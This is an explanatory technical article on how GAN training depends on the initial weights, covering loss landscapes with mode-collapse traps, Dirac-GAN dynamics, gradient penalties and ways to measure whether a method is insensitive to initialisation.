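# How GAN training depends on the initial weights, and how to test whether a method is insensitive to them

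## What is a GAN's initialisation, and what would it mean to be insensitive to it?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, most often images. The discriminator scores samples as real or generated, and the generator learns from those scores. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). GANs have long been known for unstable training. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) set a new record with a GAN for generating photographs in the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, but they still had to stop training early because their models collapsed. Part of this instability looks like luck. An engineer can train twice with the same loss, architecture,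 optimiser, hyperparameters, data and training length, change only the starting weights, and get a good generator the first time and a useless one the second.

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have taken over much of what GANs were used for, but adversarial losses are still used to speed them up. This is often done by distillation, which trains a fast student model to do in one or a few steps what a slow teacher does in many. GAN objectives are common in distillation, according to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026). *ROAD* (2026) cites several such text-to-image systems, including SDXL-Lightning, where four of the five training stages are adversarial. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey from November, includes the original GAN objective among its basic tools, and *NitroFusion2*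 (2026), from the same month, uses it in its training loss. Stand-alone GANs are also still in use. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) describes one that generates ImageNet images at 256 pixels, and *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI* (2026) uses GANs to add synthetic scans to small medical datasets.

### The losses and the updates

Let $x$ be a real sample, $z$ a vector of random noise and $G(z)$ the sample that the generator makes from it. The discriminator's output $D$ is a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a sample is real. The original loss, JS-GAN for short, is

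$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training updates the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity and the generator's weights to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{data}(x)/(p_{data}(x)+p_G(x))$. With that discriminator, the quantity equals $2\,JS - \log 4$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the real and generated distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. In that case, $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere.

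This loss has a practical weakness. Early in training the discriminator can often reject generated samples with great confidence, and $\log(1-D)$ is then almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed a second loss for the generator, the non-saturating one:

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))].$$

Let $D = \sigma(t)$, where $t$ is the discriminator's raw output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The slope of the first generator loss with respect to $t$ is $-\sigma(t)$, and the slope of the second, non-saturating loss is $-(1-\sigma(t))$. At $t=-5$ they are about $-0.0067$ and $-0.9933$, so the non-saturating loss has a slope roughly 150 times as steep. The discriminator's loss is the same in both versions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared the non-saturating loss with several later alternatives and found no evidence that any of them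 consistently beat it. Both versions score real and generated samples separately, whereas RpGAN, a later loss, scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that finding the best discriminator afresh for every change in the generator would take far too much computation. Practitioners therefore alternate between updating the two networks. The code in Fuge's teaching notes, *GAN Training Pitfalls* (2025), shows the usual loop. For each batch of real data, it generates a batch of samples, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, draws new noise, and takes one step on the generator. The ratio of discriminator steps to generator steps is a choice that belongs to the recipe. Brock and colleagues took two discriminator steps for each generator step, whereas *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues,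 2017) used two generator steps for each discriminator step in one experiment.

### What the starting draw consists of

GAN training starts from two sets of weights, one for the generator and one for the discriminator. An initialisation is one complete setting of both. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a modern baseline called R3GAN, and in its main experiments each network has roughly 25 million trainable parameters. The pairing matters because a discriminator can by chance begin with a large advantage over its particular generator. Fuge lists this among the ways a run can fail, because the discriminator may confine the generator to a region from which gradient descent cannot recover. His demonstration creates the imbalance by giving the discriminator a learning rate a hundred times higher, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show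 how often chance alone would cause it.

An initialisation scheme is the rule that sets a network's starting weights. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) used a simple one, drawing every weight in both networks from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Many later GANs copied this scheme along with the paper's architecture, DCGAN. Brock and colleagues switched to orthogonal initialisation, which fills each layer with a random matrix whose columns (or rows) are perpendicular to one another and of equal length. A square layer initialised this way changes the direction of its input but not its size.

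Fixup is more elaborate, and it answers a specific problem. In a residual network each block adds its output to its own input. Under a standard scheme the added part has about the same variance as the input, so the variance doubles at every block, and twenty blocks multiply it by about a million. Engineers usually control this with normalisation layers, which rescale the signal throughout training. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, showed that the right starting weights can do the job instead. Their scheme has three rules:

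1. Set the classification layer and the last layer of every residual branch to zero.
2. Give every other layer a standard random start, and multiply the weights inside the branches by $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$, where $L$ is the number of branches and $m$ the number of layers in each.
3. Add one learnable multiplier per branch, starting at 1, and single-number biases, starting at 0.

Zhang and colleagues regard the scaling in rule 2 as the essential part. R3GAN has no normalisation layers. Each of its branches has three layers, so the scaling factor is $L^{-1/4}$, or one half for a network with 16 branches. Huang and colleagues kept the scaling and the zeroed last layers but dropped the extras in rule 3.

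People often confuse the scheme, the draw and the seed. The scheme is a probability distribution and is part of the training recipe. The draw is the particular set of weights that one run receives, which is what "initialisation" means here. The seed is an integer that starts a random number generator. Lucic and colleagues describe random initialisation as the random seed for the initial weights, which is harmless if the seed does nothing else, but usually it does more. In Fuge's notebook, building one extra network for a plot would shift all the random numbers that follow, so the code wraps that step in a function that restores the random state afterwards. A single seed may fix the weights, the order of the data and the noise, in which case two runs with different seeds differ in all three. Separate seeds avoid the problem. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of an image generator that is not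 a GAN, used one seed for the weights and others for the data and noise. The weights a seed produces also depend on the scheme and the code, so seed 7 gives unrelated networks under the small Gaussian and orthogonal schemes.

How much of the starting point is random also differs between methods. Fixup always starts the last layer of each residual branch at zero. In distillation the random part can be far smaller. The two-step student in *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation* starts from an eight-step teacher, and its discriminator is a frozen copy of a trained diffusion model with small new heads on top. Testing this method's sensitivity to initialisation would mostly test the heads, and the result would not carry over to a GAN trained from scratch.

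### Modes, and how a generator loses them

A mode is a kind of sample in the data, such as one digit in a set of handwritten numerals, or in statistical terms a region where the data are dense. Mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few of these kinds, while mode dropping means that it loses some and keeps others. Huang and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote but then use the two terms interchangeably, as much of the literature does. Lin and colleagues identify another meaning of "collapse", in which noise vectors that are far apart all produce the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described this in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario".

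*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gave an early explanation of total collapse. The discriminator scores each sample on its own, so nothing in its gradients pushes generated samples apart, and they all move towards whichever point currently scores as most realistic. Metz and colleagues observed this on a toy dataset of eight clusters in a ring, where their standard GAN placed significant probability on only one cluster at a time and moved round the ring without settling.

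Mode dropping is harder to notice. As Metz and colleagues remark, losing the rarer modes tends to make samples look better, since what remains is typical. Lin and colleagues give a definition that does not depend on how samples look. A generator $Q$ exhibits $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-mode collapse with respect to the data $P$ if some set $S$ has $P(S)\ge\delta$ and $Q(S)\le\varepsilon$, meaning that $S$ holds a good share of the data and hardly any of the generated samples. Suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. One generator is uniform from 0.2 to 1 and misses the first fifth. Another covers the whole interval, with density 0.6 on the left half and 1.4 on the right. Both are at total variation distance 0.2 from the data, but the first has $(0, 0.2)$-mode collapse, while the second has at worst $(0.12, 0.2)$-mode collapse for the same $\delta$. A single distance can therefore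 fail to reveal mode collapse, which is the failure that a bad initialisation is supposed to cause.

### Three measures

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a trained image classifier, and took the outputs of its last pooling layer as features. They then treated each set of features as a Gaussian and computed

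$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images and $m_w$ and $C_w$ those for the real ones. Lower is better. FID gets worse when modes go missing, but it cannot detect copying: a model that merely stored the training set would score perfectly, as Lucic and colleagues note.

The older Inception Score, due to Salimans and colleagues, is $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x\,KL(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)))$. It is high when the classifier is sure of each image's label $y$ and the labels vary across images. It is computed without the real data, and a generator that produces only one image per class can get the maximum score.

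Stacked MNIST lets researchers count directly how many modes a GAN recovers. Metz and colleagues built it by stacking three randomly chosen handwritten digits into the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 known modes. A classifier identifies the digit in each channel of a generated image, and a mode usually counts as recovered if at least one generated image belongs to it. *InfoMax-GAN* (2020), for example, states this rule.

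That rule is generous. Lin and colleagues generated 26,000 images per test, so a perfect generator would make about 26 of each mode. A generator that made some mode 26 times too rarely would still get credit for it 63% of the time. The count also depends on how many images the tester generates, so counts from different sample sizes are not comparable. Researchers therefore usually also report the KL divergence between the generated share of each mode and an even split, which is zero when all 1,000 modes are equally common. In Huang and colleagues' comparison table, two earlier models, PresGAN and Adv. DSM, both recover all 1,000 modes, but their divergences are 0.12 and 1.49. In natural logarithms, 1.49 is as uneven as an equal spread over only about 225 modes.

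### The score as a random variable, and what "insensitive" can mean

Fix a recipe $r$ and call its final score, by FID or any other measure, $S$. Then

$$S = f_r(\theta_0, \omega),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights of both networks and $\omega$ is everything else that is random, from the order of the data to the images generated for scoring. One run gives one value of $S$. Lucic and colleagues argued on these grounds that a comparison of GANs should summarise the distribution of results and not quote the best, because the best improves with the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, with no change to the recipe at all.

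"Insensitive to initialisation" is a claim about how $S$ depends on $\theta_0$. It can mean a small spread across draws, few failed runs, or no change under a different initialisation scheme. None of these implies another, so each needs its own evidence.

A method is usually called insensitive to its initialisation if the standard deviation of $S$ is small over many draws of the initial weights, with the recipe, including the initialisation scheme, held fixed. For example, the final configuration of Brock and colleagues at their larger network width had an FID of 8.51 ± 0.32 over eight random initialisations, a spread of under 4% of the mean. Yet training was not stable in any of the eight runs. They all collapsed, after about 165,000 ± 13,000 iterations, and the scores come from before that point.

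A low failure rate is a separate matter, because an average can hide failures or leave them out. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, a competing method covered no modes in two of its ten runs. Its KL divergence could not be computed for those runs, so they averaged the other eight and said so. A reader who saw only that average would not know that a fifth of the runs had failed. To count failures, an experimenter has to decide before the first run what counts as one, such as training that diverges, a mode count below some number or an FID above some value.

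Independence of the scheme is the most demanding sense of insensitivity and the easiest to overlook, because a study that redraws weights from one distribution doesn't test it. In image classification, for example, Zhang and colleagues could not train a 110-layer residual network without normalisation from the standard Xavier scheme, even at a tenth of the learning rate that worked with Fixup. Presumably new draws from the Xavier scheme would also have failed, in which case the results would vary little between draws but depend almost entirely on the scheme. R3GAN relies on Fixup to prevent the same problem, exploding variance. For a GAN of that design, a claim of insensitivity could therefore only cover a stated range of schemes, all of which keep the signal at a workable size when training begins.

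## Does the GAN loss contain traps that catch some starting points?

The original GAN loss does contain traps, at least in an idealised version of training where the discriminator always gives its best response. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, proved this by treating generation as a problem of moving points around. They take $n$ real points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $n$ generated points $y_1,\dots,y_n$, let the generator put its points anywhere, and let the discriminator be any continuous function. Each arrangement $Y$ of the generated points then has one loss value, the value after the discriminator has done its best against it:

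$$\phi_{JS}(Y,X)=\sup_D \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\log D(x_i)+\log(1-D(y_i))\right].$$

This is half the usual JS-GAN objective, so its lowest value is $-\log 2\approx-0.693$ rather than $-\log 4$. The landscape is this value plotted over all arrangements. A strict local minimum is an arrangement from which every small move raises the loss, and a basin is the region around it. A strict local minimum that isn't the best arrangement overall is a trap.

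### Two real points and two generated points

With two points of each kind, the calculation fits on a few lines. The discriminator can score each location separately, so the loss is a sum over locations. At a location with $a$ real and $b$ generated points, the best score is $D=a/(a+b)$. Where only one kind of point is present, the discriminator can approach a perfect score and the location adds nothing to the loss. That leaves four cases:

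- **Solution.** One generated point sits on each real point, so $D=1/2$ at both. The loss is $\frac14\cdot 4\log\frac12\approx-0.693$.
- **Collapse.** Both generated points sit on $x_1$, so $D(x_1)=1/3$ and $D(x_2)\to1$. The loss is $\frac14(\log\frac13+2\log\frac23)\approx-0.477$.
- **One match.** One generated point sits on a real point and the other on neither. The loss is $\frac14\cdot2\log\frac12\approx-0.347$.
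- **No match.** The discriminator separates everything and the loss is 0.

At collapse, both generated points sit at $x_1$. If one moves even slightly, the discriminator can distinguish it from the real data, and the loss jumps to $-0.347$. If both move, the loss jumps to 0. Every small move therefore raises the loss by at least 0.131, so collapse is a strict local minimum. The loss at the solution is 0.216 lower than at collapse, but to get there one point has to move from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and the loss stays at $-0.347$ until that point arrives.

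The trap exists because a second generated point on $x_1$ still lowers the sum inside the brackets. The first generated point to land on a real point lowers the sum by 1.386, and a second on the same real point lowers it by a further 0.523. The second point would lower the sum more on $x_2$, but less in the empty space between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### What pairing changes

RpGAN scores each generated point against a real partner. In its logistic version, RS-GAN, the loss is

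$$\phi_{RS}(Y,X)=\sup_f\,\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(f(x_i)-f(y_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the discriminator's raw output and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The discriminator gains by making each difference $f(y_i)-f(x_i)$ as negative as possible.

Suppose both generated points are at $x_1$ again. Since $y_1$ is at the same point as its partner $x_1$, its difference is zero for any $f$, and it contributes $-\frac12\log2$. The partner of $y_2$ is $x_2$, so its difference is $f(x_1)-f(x_2)$. The discriminator can make this arbitrarily negative, so the contribution goes to 0. The total is $-0.347$. As $y_2$ moves towards $x_2$, the total stays at $-0.347$ until $y_2$ reaches $x_2$, where it drops to $-0.693$. The loss therefore no longer has to rise between collapse and the solution.

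| Arrangement | JS-GAN | RS-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| One generated point on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both generated points on one real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on a real point, the other on neither | −0.347 | −0.347 if on its own partner, otherwise 0 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

However, only one of the two points can move away from collapse without changing the RS-GAN loss. If $y_1$ moves, the loss rises to 0. No small move from collapse lowers the loss, so collapse is still a local minimum, though not a strict one. Huang and colleagues summarise the result by writing that the RpGAN landscape has no local minima corresponding to mode dropping, which is slightly too strong because the theorem rules out only strict local minima.

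### The general theorems

Sun and colleagues extend the two-point result to any $n$ and to a family they call separable GANs, whose losses have the form $h_1(f(x_i))+h_2(-f(y_i))$ summed over the points. The family includes JS-GAN and the hinge and least-squares losses. Let $\xi(m)=\sup_t[h_1(t)+m\,h_2(-t)]$, the most the discriminator can get at a real point with $m$ generated points on it. The theorem assumes that the real points are distinct, that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have supremum 0, and that two inequalities hold:

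1. $\xi(m)<\xi(m-1)$: every further generated point on a real point lowers the loss.
2. $\xi(m)>m\,\xi(1)$ for $m\ge2$: stacking $m$ points on one real point lowers it less than spreading them over $m$ real points.

For JS-GAN, $\xi(m)=m\log m-(m+1)\log(m+1)$, which is 0, −1.386, −1.910 and −2.249 for $m$ from 0 to 3. By inequality 1, any arrangement with every generated point on some real point is a strict local minimum, because a small move can only take generated points off real ones. By inequality 2, only the one-to-one arrangements reach the lowest value. Of the $n^n$ ways to assign $n$ generated points to $n$ real ones, $n!$ are one-to-one, and the other $n^n-n!$ are traps. There are 2 traps for $n=2$, 21 for $n=3$ and nearly ten billion for $n=10$. Of the 21 traps for $n=3$, three have all the generated points on one real point (loss −0.375) and eighteen have two on one and one on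 another (−0.549).

The RpGAN theorem assumes that the real points are distinct and that the function $h$ is concave, with supremum 0 and $h(0)<0$. The lowest loss is then $h(0)$, and only one-to-one arrangements reach it. Every arrangement has a continuous path to one of these along which the loss never rises. The logistic, hinge and least-squares versions of RpGAN meet the conditions on $h$, but the Wasserstein GAN loss, $h(t)=t$, does not, because it has no upper bound.

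The proof, in the appendix to *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, turns an arrangement into a graph with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever $y_i$ sits on $x_j$. Around a closed loop of arrows, the differences $f(y_i)-f(x_i)$ add up to zero, so the discriminator cannot make them all negative. Since $h$ is concave, its best choice is to set them all to zero. Off the loops, it can make every difference arbitrarily negative. For RS-GAN the loss is therefore $-\frac{\log 2}{n}$ times the number of real points on loops. If a real point $x_i$ is on no loop, moving its partner $y_i$ onto it breaks no existing loop, so the loss stays level during the move and falls by $\frac{\log 2}{n}$ at the end. At most $n$ such moves reach the solution.

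A real generator can move its samples only by changing its weights, whereas the theorems let the samples move freely. To extend the theorems to real generators, Sun and colleagues assume that the discriminator can take any values at $2n$ distinct points, that the generator can map any $n$ noise vectors to any $n$ points, and that a continuous change of the weights can produce any continuous movement of the samples. Some very wide networks meet these conditions. One sufficient condition, given in the appendix, is that the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are input vectors. To meet this condition for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, the generator would need at least 50,000 neurons in that layer.

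### From a basin to a random outcome

The initial weights decide where the first generated samples land and how the first discriminator scores them. If the landscape has several basins, two draws from the same initialization scheme can start in different basins and end in different places, even when the rest of training is identical. The failure rate is then the share of starting points that lead to a bad basin. Suppose, as a crude model, that each generated point moved to a real point at random. A run would cover every real point half the time with two points, 2 times in 9 with three, and about once in 2,800 with ten. GANs do far better than this, so their points must often avoid or escape the traps. According to the appendix, a bad landscape implies that some bad starting points exist, but not that a typical start is bad. Sun and colleagues also constructed bad starting points, from which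 JS-GAN did much worse than RS-GAN.

Sun and colleagues tested the trap's effect on training in a small experiment. The data were 100 points on a line, about half near 0 and half near 4. The discriminator's hidden layers were 10 wide and the generator's were 5 wide, and each iteration took ten steps on each network. They used the non-saturating versions of both losses. In the JS-GAN run they examine closely, the discriminator's loss fell to about 0.48, the collapse value with its sign reversed. At iteration 2,800 the generated points lay near 0, with $D(0)\approx1/3$ and $D(4)\approx1$, as in the two-point calculation. RS-GAN also passed near its collapse value, about 0.35, but moved away from it after 800 iterations. Across runs, JS-GAN took about two to four times as long as RS-GAN.

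At this width, JS-GAN eventually recovered both clusters, so the basin only delayed it. The run above would count as collapsed if training stopped at iteration 2,800, but as a success later on. With narrower networks, some JS-GAN runs stayed stuck for all 5,000 iterations. The match with theory also depended on the settings. With some learning rates and step counts, the discriminator loss never reached 0.48, which Sun and colleagues take to mean that the run only partly entered the basin.

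### Unequal clusters

Collapse gets worse when one cluster is bigger than the other. Let the larger cluster hold a share $\alpha$ of the data and put all the generated points on it. The JS-GAN loss is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\log\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}+\frac12\log\frac{1}{1+\alpha},$$

which is −0.477 for equal clusters and −0.561 when the larger one holds two thirds. The collapsed generator now covers more of the data, so the discriminator has fewer unmatched real points to score confidently. Sun and colleagues measure the depth of the basin from the no-match state, where the loss is 0, and by that measure it has deepened from 0.477 to 0.561. They predicted that JS-GAN would have more trouble escaping.

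In the experiment with a 2:1 split and the other settings unchanged, JS-GAN collapsed and its loss ended near −0.56, while RS-GAN reproduced the 2:1 split. On a set of handwritten 5s and 7s with four or five times as many 7s (the appendix gives both ratios), JS-GAN produced only 7s, while RS-GAN produced thirteen 5s in a sample of 64. With equal numbers of each digit, both losses produced a balanced mix.

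The explanation is less certain than the result, because the basin's depth depends on the reference point. Suppose the surplus generated points leave the large cluster together and move toward the small one. The loss in transit is $-\alpha\log2$, so the climb out of collapse is 0.131 for equal clusters but 0.099 for the 2:1 split, which makes the unbalanced basin shallower. The net drop in loss from escaping also shrinks, from 0.216 to 0.132. Either the no-match state is the better reference point, because a generator leaving collapse tends to stop matching both clusters, or something other than the barrier's height keeps the unbalanced run in place. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

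### The older result that the loss is convex

All this seems to contradict the 2014 result by Goodfellow and colleagues that, with the discriminator at its best response, the objective is convex in the generated density $p_G$ and so has no bad local minima. For any fixed discriminator, the objective is linear in $p_G$ because an expectation is linear in the density. The best response takes the supremum over discriminators, and a supremum of linear functions is convex.

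Both results are correct, but they describe different ways of moving probability. In the convex picture, the generator adjusts the density directly, so probability can move from $x_1$ to $x_2$ without crossing the space between. If all the probability starts on $x_1$, transferring a quarter of it lowers the loss from −0.477 to −0.659, and transferring another quarter lowers it to −0.693, with no barrier. A real generator changes the density by moving samples, and a sample moving from $x_1$ to $x_2$ has to pass through places where the discriminator can reject it. Sun and colleagues show this more generally with an arbitrarily wiggly function $f$. The average of $f$ over a distribution is linear in the distribution, but as a function of the positions of finitely many samples it is as wiggly as $f$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the gap between the population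 game and the trained system, with its finite samples, finite networks and alternating steps, one source of instability.

How much the difference matters depends on how many samples have to move at once. Take 100 generated points, all sitting on one of two equal clusters of 50 real points. By the appendix's formula, the loss rises by only 0.002 when a single point leaves, then falls by 0.025 when it reaches the other cluster. If fifty points leave together, the rise is 0.131. As the number of points grows, the rise from moving one at a time shrinks towards zero, and the convex analysis becomes accurate again. The traps exist for every $n$, but their number is a poor guide to how hard they are to leave. The argument that they are serious depends on the generator moving many samples together, which is plausible because all its samples share the same weights. According to the appendix, an entire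 mode has to move together when there are several separate modes in a high-dimensional space.

### Does training follow this landscape?

The theorems describe a generator minimising its loss against a perfect, unrestricted discriminator, which is very different from how GANs are trained. In the two-point example, that loss takes only four values, so it is flat almost everywhere and gradient descent on it would not move.

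Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, make this objection to a whole line of theory, in which they include the work of Sun and colleagues. When the generated and real samples do not coincide, the Jensen–Shannon loss is constant, yet GANs train. They attribute this to alternating training, in which the generator follows the slope of the current discriminator and treats it as fixed. An unrestricted best discriminator has no definite slope, because the loss constrains its values only at the samples. The useful slope comes from the discriminator being a neural network trained for a limited number of steps, so a loss landscape that leaves out the network omits what moves the samples.

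A model with a smoother discriminator suggests that the trap survives in altered form. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) analyses joint gradient updates of both players. The discriminator builds its scores from smooth bumps of a set width around the real and generated points, and the loss compares average scores, so the model isn't JS-GAN. Exact collapse is unstable in this model. When more generated mass than real mass gathers at a real point, the discriminator slopes away from that point and pushes the generated points off. But if the real points are much further apart than the bumps are wide, and not too many generated points are near one of them, there are stable equilibria close to that real point, at a distance proportional to the bump width. The paper calls this approximate mode collapse. In simulations with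 100 trials at each width, failures were most common when the bumps were narrow, while very wide bumps led to slow convergence and oscillation. Whether a starting point is trapped therefore depends on the discriminator as well as the loss.

The RpGAN theorem is also limited. It guarantees a path along which the loss never rises, but the loss is flat along much of that path, and there it doesn't push the generator forward. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may not follow the path, and Huang and colleagues prove that RpGAN without gradient penalties does not always converge. Sun and colleagues also say that a good starting point, long training, wide networks and careful tuning might hide the bad basins of JS-GAN in practice.

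Image experiments favour pairing, but not consistently. On CIFAR-10, with a standard convolutional network, RS-GAN had an FID of 33.79 against 49.13 for JS-GAN. On STL-10, another image set, RS-GAN did slightly worse, with 52.54 against 50.38. Adding spectral normalisation, which limits how steep the discriminator can be, reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.91. Sun and colleagues suspect that it smooths the landscape. If so, the choice of loss matters most in recipes that have no other protection against traps.

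Huang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, training the same small residual network on Stacked MNIST with the classic loss and with RpGAN, using the same two gradient penalties, R1 and R2. Both runs were stable. The classic loss recovered 693 of the 1,000 modes, with a KL divergence of 0.927, while RpGAN recovered all 1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.078. The landscape argument predicts this difference when non-convergence isn't a factor. But the table gives only one result per loss, with no spread, so we can't tell how much either would vary with new initial weights.

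A generator can cover every mode without reaching the minimum in the theorem, where the generated points match the real ones one to one. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained R3GAN, which uses RpGAN with both penalties, on two synthetic datasets. On both datasets, R3GAN still mapped many different noise vectors to nearly the same output.

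## Does the way the two networks are updated make the starting point matter?

Yes, the updates can make the starting point matter even when the loss has no traps. The landscape theorems don't cover the small gradient steps that train the two networks, simultaneously or in turn. Depending on the update rule, these steps can reduce the networks' initial distance from the solution, preserve it indefinitely, or increase it.

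### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with the Dirac-GAN, which is small enough to solve by hand. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and puts all its samples at the point $\theta$. The discriminator also has one parameter, $\psi$, and its output is $D(x)=\psi x$. The sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far, so a high output marks a sample as generated. The objective is

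$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}),$$

which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. The only solution is $\theta=\psi=0$, with the generated samples on the data and the discriminator flat.

With infinitely small steps, the parameters follow

$$\dot\theta=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta).$$

To see how far the pair is from the solution, differentiate half the sum of squares:

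$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\theta^2+\psi^2}{2}=\theta\dot\theta+\psi\dot\psi=-\theta\psi f'(\psi\theta)+\psi\theta f'(\psi\theta)=0.$$

The pair of parameters stays at its starting distance from the solution, so it moves around a circle. Near the solution, $f'$ is about 1/2, so a full turn takes $4\pi\approx12.6$ units of time, or about 126 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

A good generator at the start doesn't help on its own. Suppose the generated samples start on the data, at $\theta=0$, but the discriminator has slope $\psi=1$. The slope pushes the samples off the data, and a quarter of a turn later $\theta=-1$ and the discriminator is flat. The pair's starting distance from the equilibrium is what matters, and it depends on both networks.

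If both parameters take a step of size $h$ simultaneously, the sum of their squares is multiplied by $1+h^2f'(\psi\theta)^2$, which is always above 1, so the pair spirals outward from every start and at every learning rate. At $h=0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 3.5 in 1,000 steps when the pair is near the solution. A pair that starts ten times further out than another stays about ten times further out, as long as both remain near the solution. If the networks take turns, as they usually do in GAN training, the pair neither spirals out nor converges. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles in simulation.

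Mescheder and colleagues found that the non-saturating loss, which practitioners generally use, does make the continuous Dirac-GAN converge, but extremely slowly. Averaged over a turn, the distance $r$ to the solution shrinks at the rate $r^3/16$, so going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 6,300 turns. With simultaneous steps, the outward drift cancels this weak pull at a radius of about $\sqrt{2h}$, which is 0.45 for $h=0.1$. Pairs that start nearer or moderately further out all end up circling at that radius, so their final distance does not depend on their starting distance, but they never reach the solution.

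Larger networks can also cycle during training. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in GANs*, trained a small GAN with the non-saturating loss on eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generated samples rotated around the ring, and each network at iteration 20,000 was very similar to its state at iteration 3,000. In all ten runs on handwritten digits, the generated images kept changing shape and the discriminator's slopes around real images reversed during training. A training recipe can therefore have a small spread between runs because it fails every time.

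The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because all its data sit at one point. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same instability can arise whenever the data lie on a thin surface within a larger space, as images probably do, because the discriminator can then slope away from the surface without increasing its loss. Earlier work had shown that training converges from starting points near the equilibrium when the data are spread smoothly over the whole space. RpGAN, which pairs real and generated samples, doesn't remove the instability. Huang and colleagues found that using it on the Dirac-GAN changes the objective only by a constant, so the two networks follow the same circles. RpGAN removes the strict traps from the landscape, but training can still fail to converge.

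### What a gradient penalty changes

The generator is pushed off the data because nothing flattens the discriminator there. Mescheder and colleagues therefore proposed two simple penalties on its slope:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{real}}\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{generated}}\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2.$$

The discriminator pays $R_1$ for steepness at real samples and $R_2$ for steepness at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so both penalties equal $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ and the discriminator's equation becomes $\dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta)-\gamma\psi$. Close to the solution, the two equations are approximately linear, and their behaviour depends on the eigenvalues

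$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

A negative real part means that small displacements die away, and an imaginary part means that they rotate as they do. (In the RpGAN version, Huang and colleagues print $f'(0)$ without the square, but their own matrix gives the square.) Since $f'(0)=1/2$, the values are easy to work out:

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Time for the slowest part to halve |
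|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | never |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 14 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | 1.4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | 28 |

Without the penalty, the real part is zero and the pair circles. Any positive penalty makes the pair converge if the learning rate $h$ is small enough, but a very strong penalty makes convergence slow again because the discriminator is then too flat to move the generator quickly. For $\gamma$ below 1, simultaneous updates converge only if $h<4\gamma$, so they do not converge with a penalty of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1.

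With infinitely small steps, the penalised Dirac-GAN converges to the solution from every starting point. The sum of squares $\theta^2+\psi^2$ now falls at the rate $2\gamma\psi^2$. This rate is zero only when $\psi=0$, and $\psi$ cannot stay at zero unless $\theta=0$ too.

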